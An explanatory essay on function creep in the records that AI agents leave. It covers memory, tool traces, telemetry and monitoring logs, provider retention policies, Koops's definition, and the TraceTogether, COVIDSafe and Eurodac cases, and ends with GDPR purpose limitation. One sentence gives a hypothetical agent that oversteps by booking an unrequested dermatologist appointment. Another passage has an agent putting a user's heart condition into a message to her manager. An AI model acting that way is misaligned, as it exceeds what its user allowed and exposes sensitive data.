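# Function creep in the memory, logs and telemetry of AI agents

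## What AI agents record, and who holds the records

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a database. For example, it can compare flights with its user's calendar and buy a ticket. This work leaves records, which often outlast the task. A company that keeps them to make sure its agent runs properly may later want them for advertising, training new models or judging its staff, and the police or a court may ask for them. Function creep is the gradual spread of data into uses like these. The scope for it depends on what the records contain and who holds them.

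Several parties can hold an agent's records. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, or Google with Gemini. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work for its staff or customers. Tool vendors, such as the operator of a booking site, receive whatever the agent sends them. Some records are also stored on the user's laptop or phone, or at least start there.

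### Why a language model needs stored state

A language model retains nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes each prompt, calls the tools, reads the results and repeats the process until the task is complete. An agent seems to recall what it did a minute ago because the harness saved the text and sent it back to the model.

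Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the arrangement into a formula. At step *t* the agent draws its next action *a* like this:

*aₜ* ~ π(*aₜ* | *I*, *oₜ*, *mₜ*), where *mₜ* = Retrieve(*M*, *oₜ*)

Here π gives the probability of each possible action, *I* is the fixed instructions, and *o* is what the agent has just observed, such as a website's reply. *M* is everything in the store, and *m* is the part of it that the harness fetches as relevant to the current step. Luo and colleagues separate the two for engineering reasons, but the distinction matters at least as much for privacy, because a leak, a court order or a new business plan can reach all of *M* even though a single step needs only *m*.

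The text that the model receives in one call (*I*, *o* and *m* together) is the working context. The raw history is the full sequence of observations and actions from past sessions. Memory is what an agent stores about a user or task for use in later sessions. The raw history can serve as memory, but an agent can also summarize a session in a short note. Luo and colleagues point out that the note then becomes a separate entry, independent of the session. Deleting a conversation will therefore not delete what the agent concluded from it unless a designer has linked the two.

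Other records mainly serve the people who run the system. A tool trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's tool calls, with their inputs and results. Telemetry is data about use rather than content, such as times, volumes, features and errors. A monitoring log stores prompts, outputs and scores from classifiers, which are software that rates text for signs of trouble, so that someone can look for misuse or misbehaviour. These records overlap, since a tool trace is usually part of the raw history and a monitoring log may copy parts of both.

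### One appointment, nine records

Suppose an employee of a logistics firm types to the company's agent, "Find a cardiologist near the office next week, any morning except Thursday. The referral is in my email." The firm built the agent on a provider's API, which lets the firm's software call the provider's, and connected the agent to staff mail, calendars and a browser.

The harness sends the request to the model. The model calls the calendar tool, which returns the whole week, including an entry that reads "HR, confidential". A mail search for "referral" then returns a letter with a date of birth, an insurance number and a suspected diagnosis. The agent opens the clinic's site and fills in the form, taking screenshots as it goes. The clinic confirms an appointment for Tuesday at nine. The agent adds it to the calendar and saves a note that this user sees a cardiologist and prefers morning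 appointments.

| Record | What it reveals | Who holds it | Does the agent need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The request, the letter, the week's meetings | Provider during each call, deployer between calls | Yes, until the clinic confirms |
| Raw history | All of that, in order | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the session; sometimes the laptop | Only to resume an interrupted task |
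| Tool trace | Search terms, form entries, the clinic's reply | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the tools | During the task; later it helps with repairs and complaints |
| Screenshots and cookies | The page contents, and a working login | The machine that runs the browser | During the visit; a saved login spares the next one |
| Memory note | A continuing heart complaint | Deployer or provider | No; it speeds up the next booking |
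| Calendar entry | Where the employee will be, perhaps why | Deployer and its calendar supplier | It is the result, though "busy" would do |
| Clinic's booking | Identity and reason for the visit | Clinic and its booking vendor | Yes, the appointment depends on it |
| Telemetry | Who used which tools, when, for how long | Provider, deployer, any analytics service | No; it helps with billing and repairs |
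| Monitoring log | Prompt, output, risk score | Provider, sometimes the deployer too | No; it helps people find misuse |

Who holds an agent's records depends on how the firm builds the agent, and the employee cannot tell from the chat window which design is in use. If the agent drives the browser through Claude's computer-use tool, the screenshots stay in the customer's own environment, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Gemini Spark, a consumer agent, can use a browser that runs on Google's side. Google then processes page content and the cookies that hold website logins, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer stores the memory, while Anthropic keeps the session transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them.

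Agents also send copies of data to other services, and deleting the original does not delete those copies. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and OpenAI warns developers that data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy. Google likewise tells Gemini users that clearing their activity does not delete data that other apps have received. Disconnecting a mail account from ChatGPT stops future access, but OpenAI keeps mail data already used in a conversation until the user deletes the conversation. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not remove files saved separately in the user's account, which could include the referral letter.

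Anthropic offers business customers a Compliance API, an interface for audits. The transcripts available through it include sessions that ran on employees' own machines in Claude Code, a programming agent, and in the Cowork app. Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years by default, or for the organisation's own conversation retention period if it has set a finite one.

Telemetry has no content in it, but if the firm's engineers named the tool "clinic_booking", the name and a timestamp reveal most of what the employee would want to keep private. OpenAI classes usage statistics and analytics as "system data" and excludes them from its promise to business customers about the region where their content stays.

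When someone uses the Gemini app with a work account, the employer's administrator sets how long chats are kept, according to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*. Google warns that the employee may not be able to change this period or see what it is.

### Needed and merely useful

Whether an agent needs a record can change during a task. An agent booking a clinic appointment needs the patient's free mornings and referral number until the clinic confirms, but not afterwards. An agent needs a record at a given time if deleting it then would make the current task fail.

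Retention periods are short when engineers set them by technical need alone. OpenAI stores a response that runs in the background for roughly ten minutes, long enough for the customer's software to collect it. Anthropic's message threads stay in working memory for at most an hour after their last use. CodeMender, a Google agent that finds and fixes software flaws, clears the customer's source code within seconds of finishing and the rest of the session record within seven days, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. By contrast, OpenAI's Responses API keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the developer opts out.

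Google used to tell customers that Gemini in its Workspace office apps saved no prompts or responses and that the data disappeared when the session ended. In February 2026, Google (2026) announced that the side panel in those apps would store conversations so that users could resume them later. Administrators can now keep this history for periods such as three months or three years, or indefinitely. The assistant had worked without the history, so storing it is useful but not necessary.

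Keeping records can make an agent more useful. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) cautions administrators that a shorter retention period leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to refer to. But more records can also hurt performance. Luo and colleagues cite research in which agents performed worse when their memory store grew without restriction, because old errors spread through it. Users also cannot always refuse retention and still use the agent. Gemini Spark runs only while the Keep Activity setting is on, even for a single task. That setting saves the user's chats for 18 months by default and lets Google use them to improve its services, including by training models.

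Once an agent finishes its task, a record that is still useful has no fixed purpose, and someone has to decide what to use it for. Function creep starts at this point. The reason for collecting the record also matters in law, because the principle of purpose limitation bars the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one stated at collection.

### How long providers keep the records

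All three providers publish how long they keep data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal Claude accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers business plans and the API. Google offers developers two services. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the simpler one, the Gemini API, and different terms apply to Google Cloud, its platform for larger customers.

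| Service | Ordinary retention | Date of the policy page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | About early November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro, Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Undated |
| Google: Gemini, personal | 18 months, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit at the user's choice; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | 15 July 2026 |
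| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | 29 May 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude business plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Undated |
| Google: Gemini app, work account | 18 months; the administrator can choose 3 or 36 months or turn history off | Undated |
| OpenAI: API | Monitoring logs up to 30 days; hosted agents and conversations until the customer deletes them | Undated, after 24 September 2026 |
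| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Undated |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days, for detecting misuse | Undated |
| Google: Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days; for "Advanced AI" models, all prompts and responses up to 30 days | Undated, 2026 |

Exceptions to the ordinary retention periods often let companies keep data longer. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Google's human reviewers read a subset of personal Gemini chats. Google disconnects those chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It keeps data on how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes their Google account. All three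 companies also reserve the right to keep data longer where the law requires it.

Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps API data. In its retention article, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days. According to its newer developer documentation, which dates from November 2026 or later, it retains no conversation content by default except for its most capable models. Both can be true if 30 days is a maximum. A customer who needs certainty would still want the retention terms in the contract.

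### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. Anthropic says it stores neither "at rest" after returning the response. OpenAI excludes customer content from its monitoring logs and overrides any instruction to store a response. Both companies grant zero data retention only to customers they approve. Google Cloud customers have to set it up themselves in several steps. Google's steps include turning off the Interactions API's default storage of conversations and avoiding the feature that grounds answers in Google Search. That feature logs queries for up to three days, and customers cannot turn off the logging.

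Even under a zero-retention arrangement, providers usually keep some data, because legal duties and suspected misuse override the arrangement. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers in every case. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, for a person to check. It can also, after written notice to a particular customer, keep and review flagged content on certain models to investigate severe risks.

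The most important exception for agents covers features that cannot work without storing data. Anthropic's zero data retention excludes its hosted agents, file storage, code-execution containers and MCP connector. OpenAI's list of ineligible services includes its hosted agents, stored conversations and the vector stores that agents search for documents. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block an ineligible feature, because the request generally goes through and the data falls under that feature's normal retention rule. A programmer at the logistics firm could therefore remove the referral letter from zero data retention by turning on one of these features, possibly without warning.

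Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule was central to a dispute that year. Anthropic has since announced a version in which the customer stores the monitoring data, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Zero data retention applies only to the provider. If the logistics firm had it, and its programmers avoided every feature it doesn't cover, the provider would discard the text of the cardiology request within moments. The firm could still keep the tool trace, the screenshots and the memory note indefinitely, and the clinic's booking vendor would keep its own copy on its own terms.

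## What function creep is, and how it happened in earlier systems

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", usually for a system that gradually comes to do more than its makers built it to do. Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, found this meaning unsatisfactory. Many systems gradually gain functions without anyone objecting, so it leaves out what people object to in function creep. In *The concept of function creep* (2021) he defined the term more narrowly, as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

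### Koops's definition, part by part

Suppose the logistics firm keeps telemetry on its agent to check the provider's bills. In spring a finance analyst breaks the costs down by team. In summer the IT department adds names to the same table and uses it to find licences that nobody needs. In autumn, although the firm has collected nothing new since spring, a manager brings the table to an appraisal and asks an employee why she uses the agent so little.

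Nobody hid the change, but it was hard to notice because each use of the table resembled the one before. Only someone who compared its uses in spring and autumn would have seen how different they were. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of "creep", but a case need not have all of them.

The change was also transformative, because a tool for checking a supplier had become a tool for judging staff. Checking the bills weekly instead of monthly would have increased the amount of an activity without changing its kind. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*, an ethics paper, describes a common form of this change, in which a technique moves from a context of care to a context of control. It also gives the milder example of driving licences, which began as a road-safety measure and gradually became identity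 papers.

"Contestable" means open to dispute, and "therewith" links the dispute to how the change happened. The change is open to dispute because it altered the system's character without anyone noticing, so nobody debated it when they should have. Koops does not claim that the new use must be wrong. The firm might have good reasons for using the table in appraisals, but it has never had to give them.

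The last part, a system's proper activity, is what it is supposed to do, which may be much narrower than what it can do. The digital-ethics course notes *function creep*, which summarise Koops, give the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. Everyone agrees on what a hammer is for, but a database's engineers, the lawyers who wrote its privacy notice and the people whose data is in it may disagree about its function from the first day.

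The definition is even harder to apply to agent memory. If a provider says that it keeps memories "to make the assistant more helpful", almost any later use fits that description, including some that would astonish the user. Taken literally, the definition would not count these uses as function creep, because the system's proper activity had no limits. A sensible reading has to consider what users could reasonably have understood, which requires judgment.

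### Innovation, breaches and agents that overstep

Innovation routinely gives systems new functions. In *TILT seminar*, a talk at Tilburg, Koops argued that a new function becomes creep when people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation that needs discussion. The same new use can therefore be innovation in one firm and creep in another. If the logistics firm had told its staff in spring that it wanted to use telemetry in appraisals, and had debated the plan with them, they would have had a chance to resist it. They might still have disliked the plan, but it would not have been function creep.

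In a data breach, someone obtains data without authority or the holder loses control of it. Function creep usually involves people who are authorized to open the file, such as a finance analyst logging in with a valid password, so security that keeps out unauthorized users doesn't prevent it.

Function creep happens when records start to serve a purpose other than the one they were kept for. It can affect the records of an agent that did exactly as it was told, so it differs from overstepping, in which an agent does something its user or deployer neither asked for nor allowed, such as booking a second appointment with a dermatologist because the referral letter mentioned a rash. An agent that reads a calendar entry marked "HR, confidential" while looking for a free morning has perhaps looked further than it needed to, but creep begins only when that entry starts to serve some other purpose.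 A single misuse, such as an administrator reading a colleague's memory notes out of curiosity, is snooping rather than creep. Giving the firm's personnel department a search box for everyone's notes would be creep, because it changes what the system does.

A system can also get worse for the people in it while its purpose stays the same. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, Markus Naarttijärvi (2022) calls one version of this a safeguard rollback. Legislators grant a surveillance power with strict limits, somebody later argues that the limits make it ineffective, and the limits are weakened. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes another version, in which a system keeps the same overall role but drifts towards one side of it. A provider that kept its monitoring logs for a year instead of 30 days, and still searched them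 only for misuse, would be rolling back a safeguard. A rule against new purposes would not prevent this, although the logs would be available for new purposes for about twelve times as long.

### Four routes to a new use

Function creep happens most simply when whoever holds the data decides to use it for a new purpose. A company installs a system to control who enters its premises, then uses it to record attendance, and then, during a pandemic, to check whether workers wear masks. Companies have also used customer data for new purposes, and regulators have penalised some of them for it.

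Data can also pass to someone else, who never made the original promise and may not know of it. For *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) interviewed people in New Jersey about their criminal records and analysed the records of 104 residents from public and private sources. Courts and police had created the data to process cases. Private companies turned it into background reports and risk scores, which determine whether someone gets a job or a flat. Lageson found wrong records, misleading records and records that their subjects could not find out about, and many respondents gave up trying to correct them. The data had become less accurate as well as being used for a new purpose, and neither the agencies nor the companies took responsibility.

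The third route is a demand from an authority. American states set up prescription databases so that doctors could see what other doctors had already prescribed. States then passed laws that gave the police access, while pharmacies kept sending the same data. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, in many places they now work as databases for criminal investigations.

An agent can also carry data into another task without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that a month after the clinic visit, the employee asks the agent to draft a message to her manager about swapping shifts. The harness searches the memory store and finds the note about the cardiologist, and the agent writes that she needs mornings free because of her heart. The retrieval step in Luo and colleagues' formula fetches whatever is relevant to the current task. Her heart condition is relevant, but that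 doesn't mean she has permitted the agent to use it in this message.

That last route has few precedents in older systems, where a person generally had to write a query or sign a contract before data moved. Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, raised a similar concern about connected household devices, which sent data without direct human involvement. Those devices sent the same kind of reading each time, but an agent composes its own messages and chooses which tool to send them to, so a designer cannot list the data flows in advance.

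### Kornweitz's objection

Arif Kornweitz, a researcher at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that the notion of function creep is misleading. Makers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, he writes, and this core feature is much of the reason people buy them. He therefore describes function creep as the "modus operandi" of these systems. In his view, calling each new use "creep" presents it as a lapse in a system that was otherwise under control, which makes whoever runs it look better.

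He supports this with a case in which no data moved. The United Nations World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, and local partners in conflict areas enter it. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying information to American intelligence. The programme maintained that Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the workers were still in danger because other people could imagine the data being used that way.

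Kornweitz's view is convincing as a description of incentives, and it fits language models better than the systems he had in mind. A road-sign classifier has fairly few other uses, but a language model can summarise, rank, search and score any text that someone has kept, so stored agent transcripts could be used in all these ways.

The objection is weaker against Koops than it first appears, because Koops's definition doesn't require creep to be rare. A routine change can still be imperceptible, transformative and open to dispute, and people have reason to dispute it earlier because it is routine. The Palantir case is also a problem for Kornweitz. It shows that people act on what they think a record might be used for, which is important, but if a feared use counts as creep, a deployer could never show that it had avoided creep.

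Kornweitz's stronger criticism is that preventing creep by restricting functions at the design stage assumes the designer can foresee those functions and stays in charge of them. He also notes that a system built to halt when a purpose looks doubtful can hurt people who need it to keep running, such as those waiting for identity documents. Some reuse is plainly good. He cites the work of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who analysed the output of a hospital risk-scoring system for a purpose its makers never intended and found that it rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones. A ban on every new use would have blocked that analysis.

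Kornweitz and Koops disagree on whether anyone can hold a system to its purpose. Three public-sector systems, each with a different kind of limit on reuse, provide a test.

### TraceTogether: a promise without a law

Singapore introduced TraceTogether early in the COVID-19 pandemic, first as a phone app and later as a small token too. Each device used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby. It encrypted this list, deleted entries after 25 days and did not record location. Contact tracers needed the list only if its owner fell ill. The design was careful by the standards of such systems, and the government published the app's code so that outsiders could check it.

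Singapore's ministers promised that TraceTogether data would be used only to contain the virus, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). In a speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), one of its members of parliament dated these "blanket assurances" to at least mid-2020. The police may already have been interested in the data by then, since they asked for it to investigate a murder committed in May 2020.

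The public learned that the police could obtain TraceTogether data after Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked the home affairs ministry about criminal investigations on 4 January 2021. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data, including TraceTogether data. The programme changed its privacy statement the same day, according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*. MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020), a page now kept by Singapore's digital ministry, carries a note that officials updated it on 6 January.

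The police power to obtain TraceTogether data came from section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which already existed and also applies to phone and bank records. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, admitted to parliament on 5 January (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

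It seems better to define a system's proper activity as what the government told people it was, since 78% of residents had joined based on what they were told. By that definition, the change was large. One could argue that no function creep occurred, because the law had not changed and the police had been able to order people to hand over the device from the day the app came out. But this defines the proper activity as whatever the law permits, which nobody downloading the app could have known and the responsible minister did not know either.

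Balakrishnan also defended the new use, telling parliament that it would be "unconscionable" to stop the police from acting when someone's life or safety was at stake, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021). That is a serious argument, and many people would accept it in a murder case. But the government could have made the same argument in March 2020, when people could have weighed it before deciding whether to install the app.

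Parliament passed a law within a month. It let public agencies use the data for contact tracing and, in criminal cases, only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape (MDDI, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). These limits overrode any other written law. An official who broke them faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The government had to delete the data once the pandemic was over.

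During the debate on the new limit, several members were already asking for the police to have the data for more offences, including those against vulnerable people. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would be useful in those cases but refused, calling it a very tough balancing act. He also said the police had requested the data only once, for the May 2020 murder, and had got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

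More than 80% of the population had the app or a token by February, so the revelation did not make most people leave the programme. However, that figure includes everyone who had ever downloaded the app or collected a token, even if they left it at home.

Singapore switched the system off in January 2024 and had deleted all the personal data, with one exception, by 1 February, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The exception is the data from the murder case, which had already been used outside its original purpose. The police will keep it indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. A later bill repealed the 2021 limits as no longer necessary, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Bill passed in Parliament*.

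TraceTogether's engineers had kept the data on the user's own device and deleted it quickly, but the police could still use section 20 to order the owner to produce the device. The same would be true of agent transcripts on an employee's laptop.

### COVIDSafe: a ban that overrode other laws

Members of Singapore's parliament asked why their country had not followed Australia. Tan replied that every country is different.

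Australia's federal government launched its COVIDSafe app in April 2020, with a Bluetooth design that drew on Singapore's. It too promised that only health officials would use the data. Less than three weeks later, parliament wrote this promise into law in the Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020. Anyone who collected, used or disclosed the app's data outside a short list of permitted purposes faced up to five years in prison. The list covered contact tracing, running the system, producing de-identified statistics and prosecuting breaches of the Act, with no exception for investigating murder or terrorism.

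The decisive clause in the Australian law cancelled the effect of any existing provision that would have allowed or required a prohibited use. This covered search warrants and production orders without the drafters having to remember every relevant law. A later Act could allow those uses only if it said so expressly. The clause would therefore still work if the drafters had overlooked a provision, as Singapore's minister had overlooked a section of one code.

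The criminal ban appears to have held until August 2022, when the government shut the app down and the law required the deletion of the central data store. Australia's inspector-general of intelligence reported in late 2020 that, despite the ban, intelligence agencies had incidentally collected some COVIDSafe data while lawfully gathering other data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

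Police may have had little interest in COVIDSafe's data, because the app was close to useless. The health minister who closed it said that it had found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. Western Australia offers a rough comparison. Its state government ran a separate app, SafeWA, with which people checked in at shops and bars, and promised that the data was for contact tracing. The federal ban did not cover SafeWA. Police used their ordinary powers to obtain check-in records for a murder investigation, and in June 2021 the state rushed through its own ban. SafeWA's records were far more useful to detectives than COVIDSafe's, so the two apps differ in more than their legal protection. Still, Australian police did use contact-tracing data that they could lawfully get.

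### Eurodac: a statute that the legislators rewrote

A legislature can repeal a statutory ban, and COVIDSafe existed for little more than two years. Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, has been running since January 2003.

The EU created Eurodac, a central fingerprint database, to help determine which single member state is responsible for each asylum claim. That is often the state where the person first arrived, and fingerprints show whether someone has already applied or entered elsewhere. Council Regulation 2725/2000 allowed data to be processed in Eurodac only for this purpose. Member states had to take the fingerprints of every applicant aged 14 or over, and Eurodac kept them for ten years. Applicants could not refuse, whereas Singaporeans in 2020 could choose not to install a contact-tracing app.

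In 2009 the European Commission proposed letting the police search Eurodac. That proposal lapsed, and the Commission tried again in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission had not shown why the police needed the fingerprints of people who were not suspected of any crime. The EU adopted the change anyway. Since July 2015, Regulation 603/2013 has allowed police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, to compare crime-scene fingerprints with those in Eurodac when they investigate terrorism or other serious crime. They must check other databases first, may not search in bulk, and need reasonable grounds to think the comparison will substantially help.

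The Commission published its Eurodac proposals, elected politicians voted on them and critics had years to respond. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* takes function creep to mean expansion without an explicit decision, and by that definition Eurodac did not creep. On Koops's definition the case is arguable. The open procedure counts against the word "imperceptibly", but the Commission presented each proposal as a modest addition to an existing database, and hardly anybody would have proposed fingerprinting all asylum seekers for the police if that database had not existed. The asylum seekers themselves had no vote and were in the worst position to notice the changes.

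A further regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable since June 2026, lowers the minimum age for taking data from 14 to six, adds facial images and makes controlling irregular migration one of the database's purposes.

### Will kept data be reused?

Many critics conclude from histories like Eurodac's that stored data will eventually be used for another purpose. Kornweitz cites a more careful version from the law scholar Paul Bernal, that the risk exists whenever data is held. The argument has four premises.

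1. Using an existing record again costs far less than collecting the data afresh.
2. Over time, somebody with power over the record, or able to acquire it, will want it for something new.
3. The limits in force at collection will not reliably stop them, because holders can rewrite their terms, legislatures can rewrite statutes and older powers may already override the promise.
4. The people in the record will seldom notice in time to prevent it.

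Therefore the longer a record exists, the likelier it is that someone will put it to a new use.

The first premise is nearly always true of digital data, though COVIDSafe showed that cheap reuse is not always worthwhile. The second depends on people finding new uses for the data, which is fairly likely for rich records such as an agent's raw history and less likely for sparse ones. The three cases differ on the third premise. Singapore's promise failed at once, Australia's statute held for the life of the app, and the EU's limit lasted twelve years from the start of operations. The fourth fits TraceTogether well, since months passed between the police request and de Souza's question, but it does not fit Eurodac, where people noticed in time but could not prevent the change.

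A little arithmetic shows what the conclusion amounts to. If the chance that a record acquires a new use in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one new use within *t* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

If the yearly chance of reuse, *p*, is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a record kept for 30 days has a 0.4% chance of being reused. The chance is 7% for a record kept for 18 months, 23% for five years and 40% for ten years, which is how long Eurodac keeps fingerprints. The two ways to lower the risk are to delete records sooner, which shortens the storage time *t*, and to set a limit on reuse that stays in force, which lowers *p*, and Australia did both.

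The independence assumption is too optimistic, because one event, such as a new government, a bankruptcy or a new technology, can raise *p* for many records at once. Companies have long kept customer emails and call transcripts that no one had the time to read. In 2015 these archives were too tedious to misuse, but language models can now read them with little effort.

### The cases nobody reports

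All this evidence consists of examples that people chose because they went wrong. A database that did its job for eight years and was then shut down gets no headlines or law review articles. The literature would look much the same if ten thousand systems kept their original purpose for every one that expanded beyond it.

Evidence from the pandemic supports this objection. *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance within the first year* of the pandemic counted 264 reports saying that surveillance tools could lead to function creep. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of the research literature, found 30 papers that raised the same concern and described the discussion as largely speculative. Many of those papers argued from what governments had done after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dozens of countries released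 contact-tracing apps, but there are few documented cases of police using them, so a prediction in 2020 that the apps would generally become police tools would have been wrong about most of them.

The literature is also biased in the other direction, because creep that nobody notices does not get into it either. If de Souza had not asked his question, TraceTogether might still count among the systems that kept their promise, even though the request in the murder case would still have been made. The known cases are therefore an undercount of unknown size, drawn from an unknown total, so we cannot estimate a rate from them. It is also hard to know how much credit to give the apps that kept to their original purpose. Many were short-lived, and many used a design in which the authorities never held a central list of contacts, so there was little to reuse.

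The objection therefore rules out telling a deployer that its agent's records are certain to end up with advertisers or the police. It does not refute the weaker claim that a holder's promise gives little protection against a party the promise does not bind. One clear case, such as TraceTogether, is enough to establish that claim, because it concerns what can happen rather than how often it does.

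Researchers could measure how often function creep happens. M.S. de Vries discussed its likelihood in an article in *Function creep en privacy* (Prins, de Vries and colleagues, 2011), an issue of a Dutch justice journal. A fair measurement would require listing databases and their stated purposes when they start, then checking all of them every few years, including the dull ones. The published retention and privacy terms of AI providers would make a reasonable starting list, if someone saves the old versions.

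## The legal test for using data for a new purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) sets out the European Union's principle of purpose limitation. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

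The rule forbids only "incompatible" uses, so a company may use data for a second purpose that is close enough to the first. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), through which the EU's national regulators then worked together, described the rule as a compromise. People need to be able to predict what will happen to their data, but data that a company already has may be useful for something else.

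The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the cardiology booking, the controller is normally the logistics firm. The provider is normally the firm's processor, meaning it handles the data on the firm's instructions. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and has to justify it separately.

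### The five compatibility factors

Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider before it uses data for a new purpose:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it includes a protected category such as health;
- the possible consequences for the person;
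- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The list is open-ended and does not assign weights to the factors. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that the context includes what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller. The controller weighs the factors itself, usually in private, and a regulator may not see the result unless someone complains or the data leaks.

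Passing this test is not enough to make a use lawful. *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a guide by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that Article 6(4) is not a legal ground in its own right. Every use of personal data also needs one of the six grounds in Article 6(1), such as consent, a contract or the controller's legitimate interests. Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible reuse can rely on the original ground, as recital 50 suggests, or needs a new one. It is clearer that a controller cannot make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground, as the Article 29 Working Party held.

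### Routes around the test

A controller can skip the weighing if the person consents to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law provides for the new use to protect an important public interest, such as national security or the investigation of crime. The law must be necessary and proportionate. If Singapore had been in the EU, purpose limitation alone would therefore probably not have kept its detectives away from TraceTogether data, because a police power like section 20 could have qualified for this exception.

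Under Article 5(1)(b), further use of data for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics is not considered incompatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller adopts suitable safeguards. This gives AI companies an incentive to call their work research.

Recital 50, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, also covers a company that finds signs of a crime in its records and wants to tell the police. Such a report counts as a legitimate interest of the controller unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. The cardiology clinic has such a duty, but the logistics firm generally doesn't, even if it holds a copy of the same referral letter.

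### How specific a purpose must be

The compatibility test compares a new use of data with the original purpose, so it works poorly when that purpose is vague. A purpose as broad as "to make the assistant more helpful" could cover almost any new use, which is also a problem for Koops's definition.

In its 2013 opinion, the Working Party said that a controller has to describe a purpose in enough detail for an outsider to tell which uses it includes. "Marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague without more detail. Excessive detail is also a problem, because people tend not to read it. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), a law firm's summary, highlights the advice to divide broad purposes into sub-purposes and not to rely on general terms and conditions to justify new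 uses.

For the logistics firm's agent, "to operate and improve our digital workplace" would fail this standard. "To carry out the tasks you give the agent, and for 30 days afterwards to find out why a task failed" would probably meet it, since an employee could tell that it does not cover appraisals.

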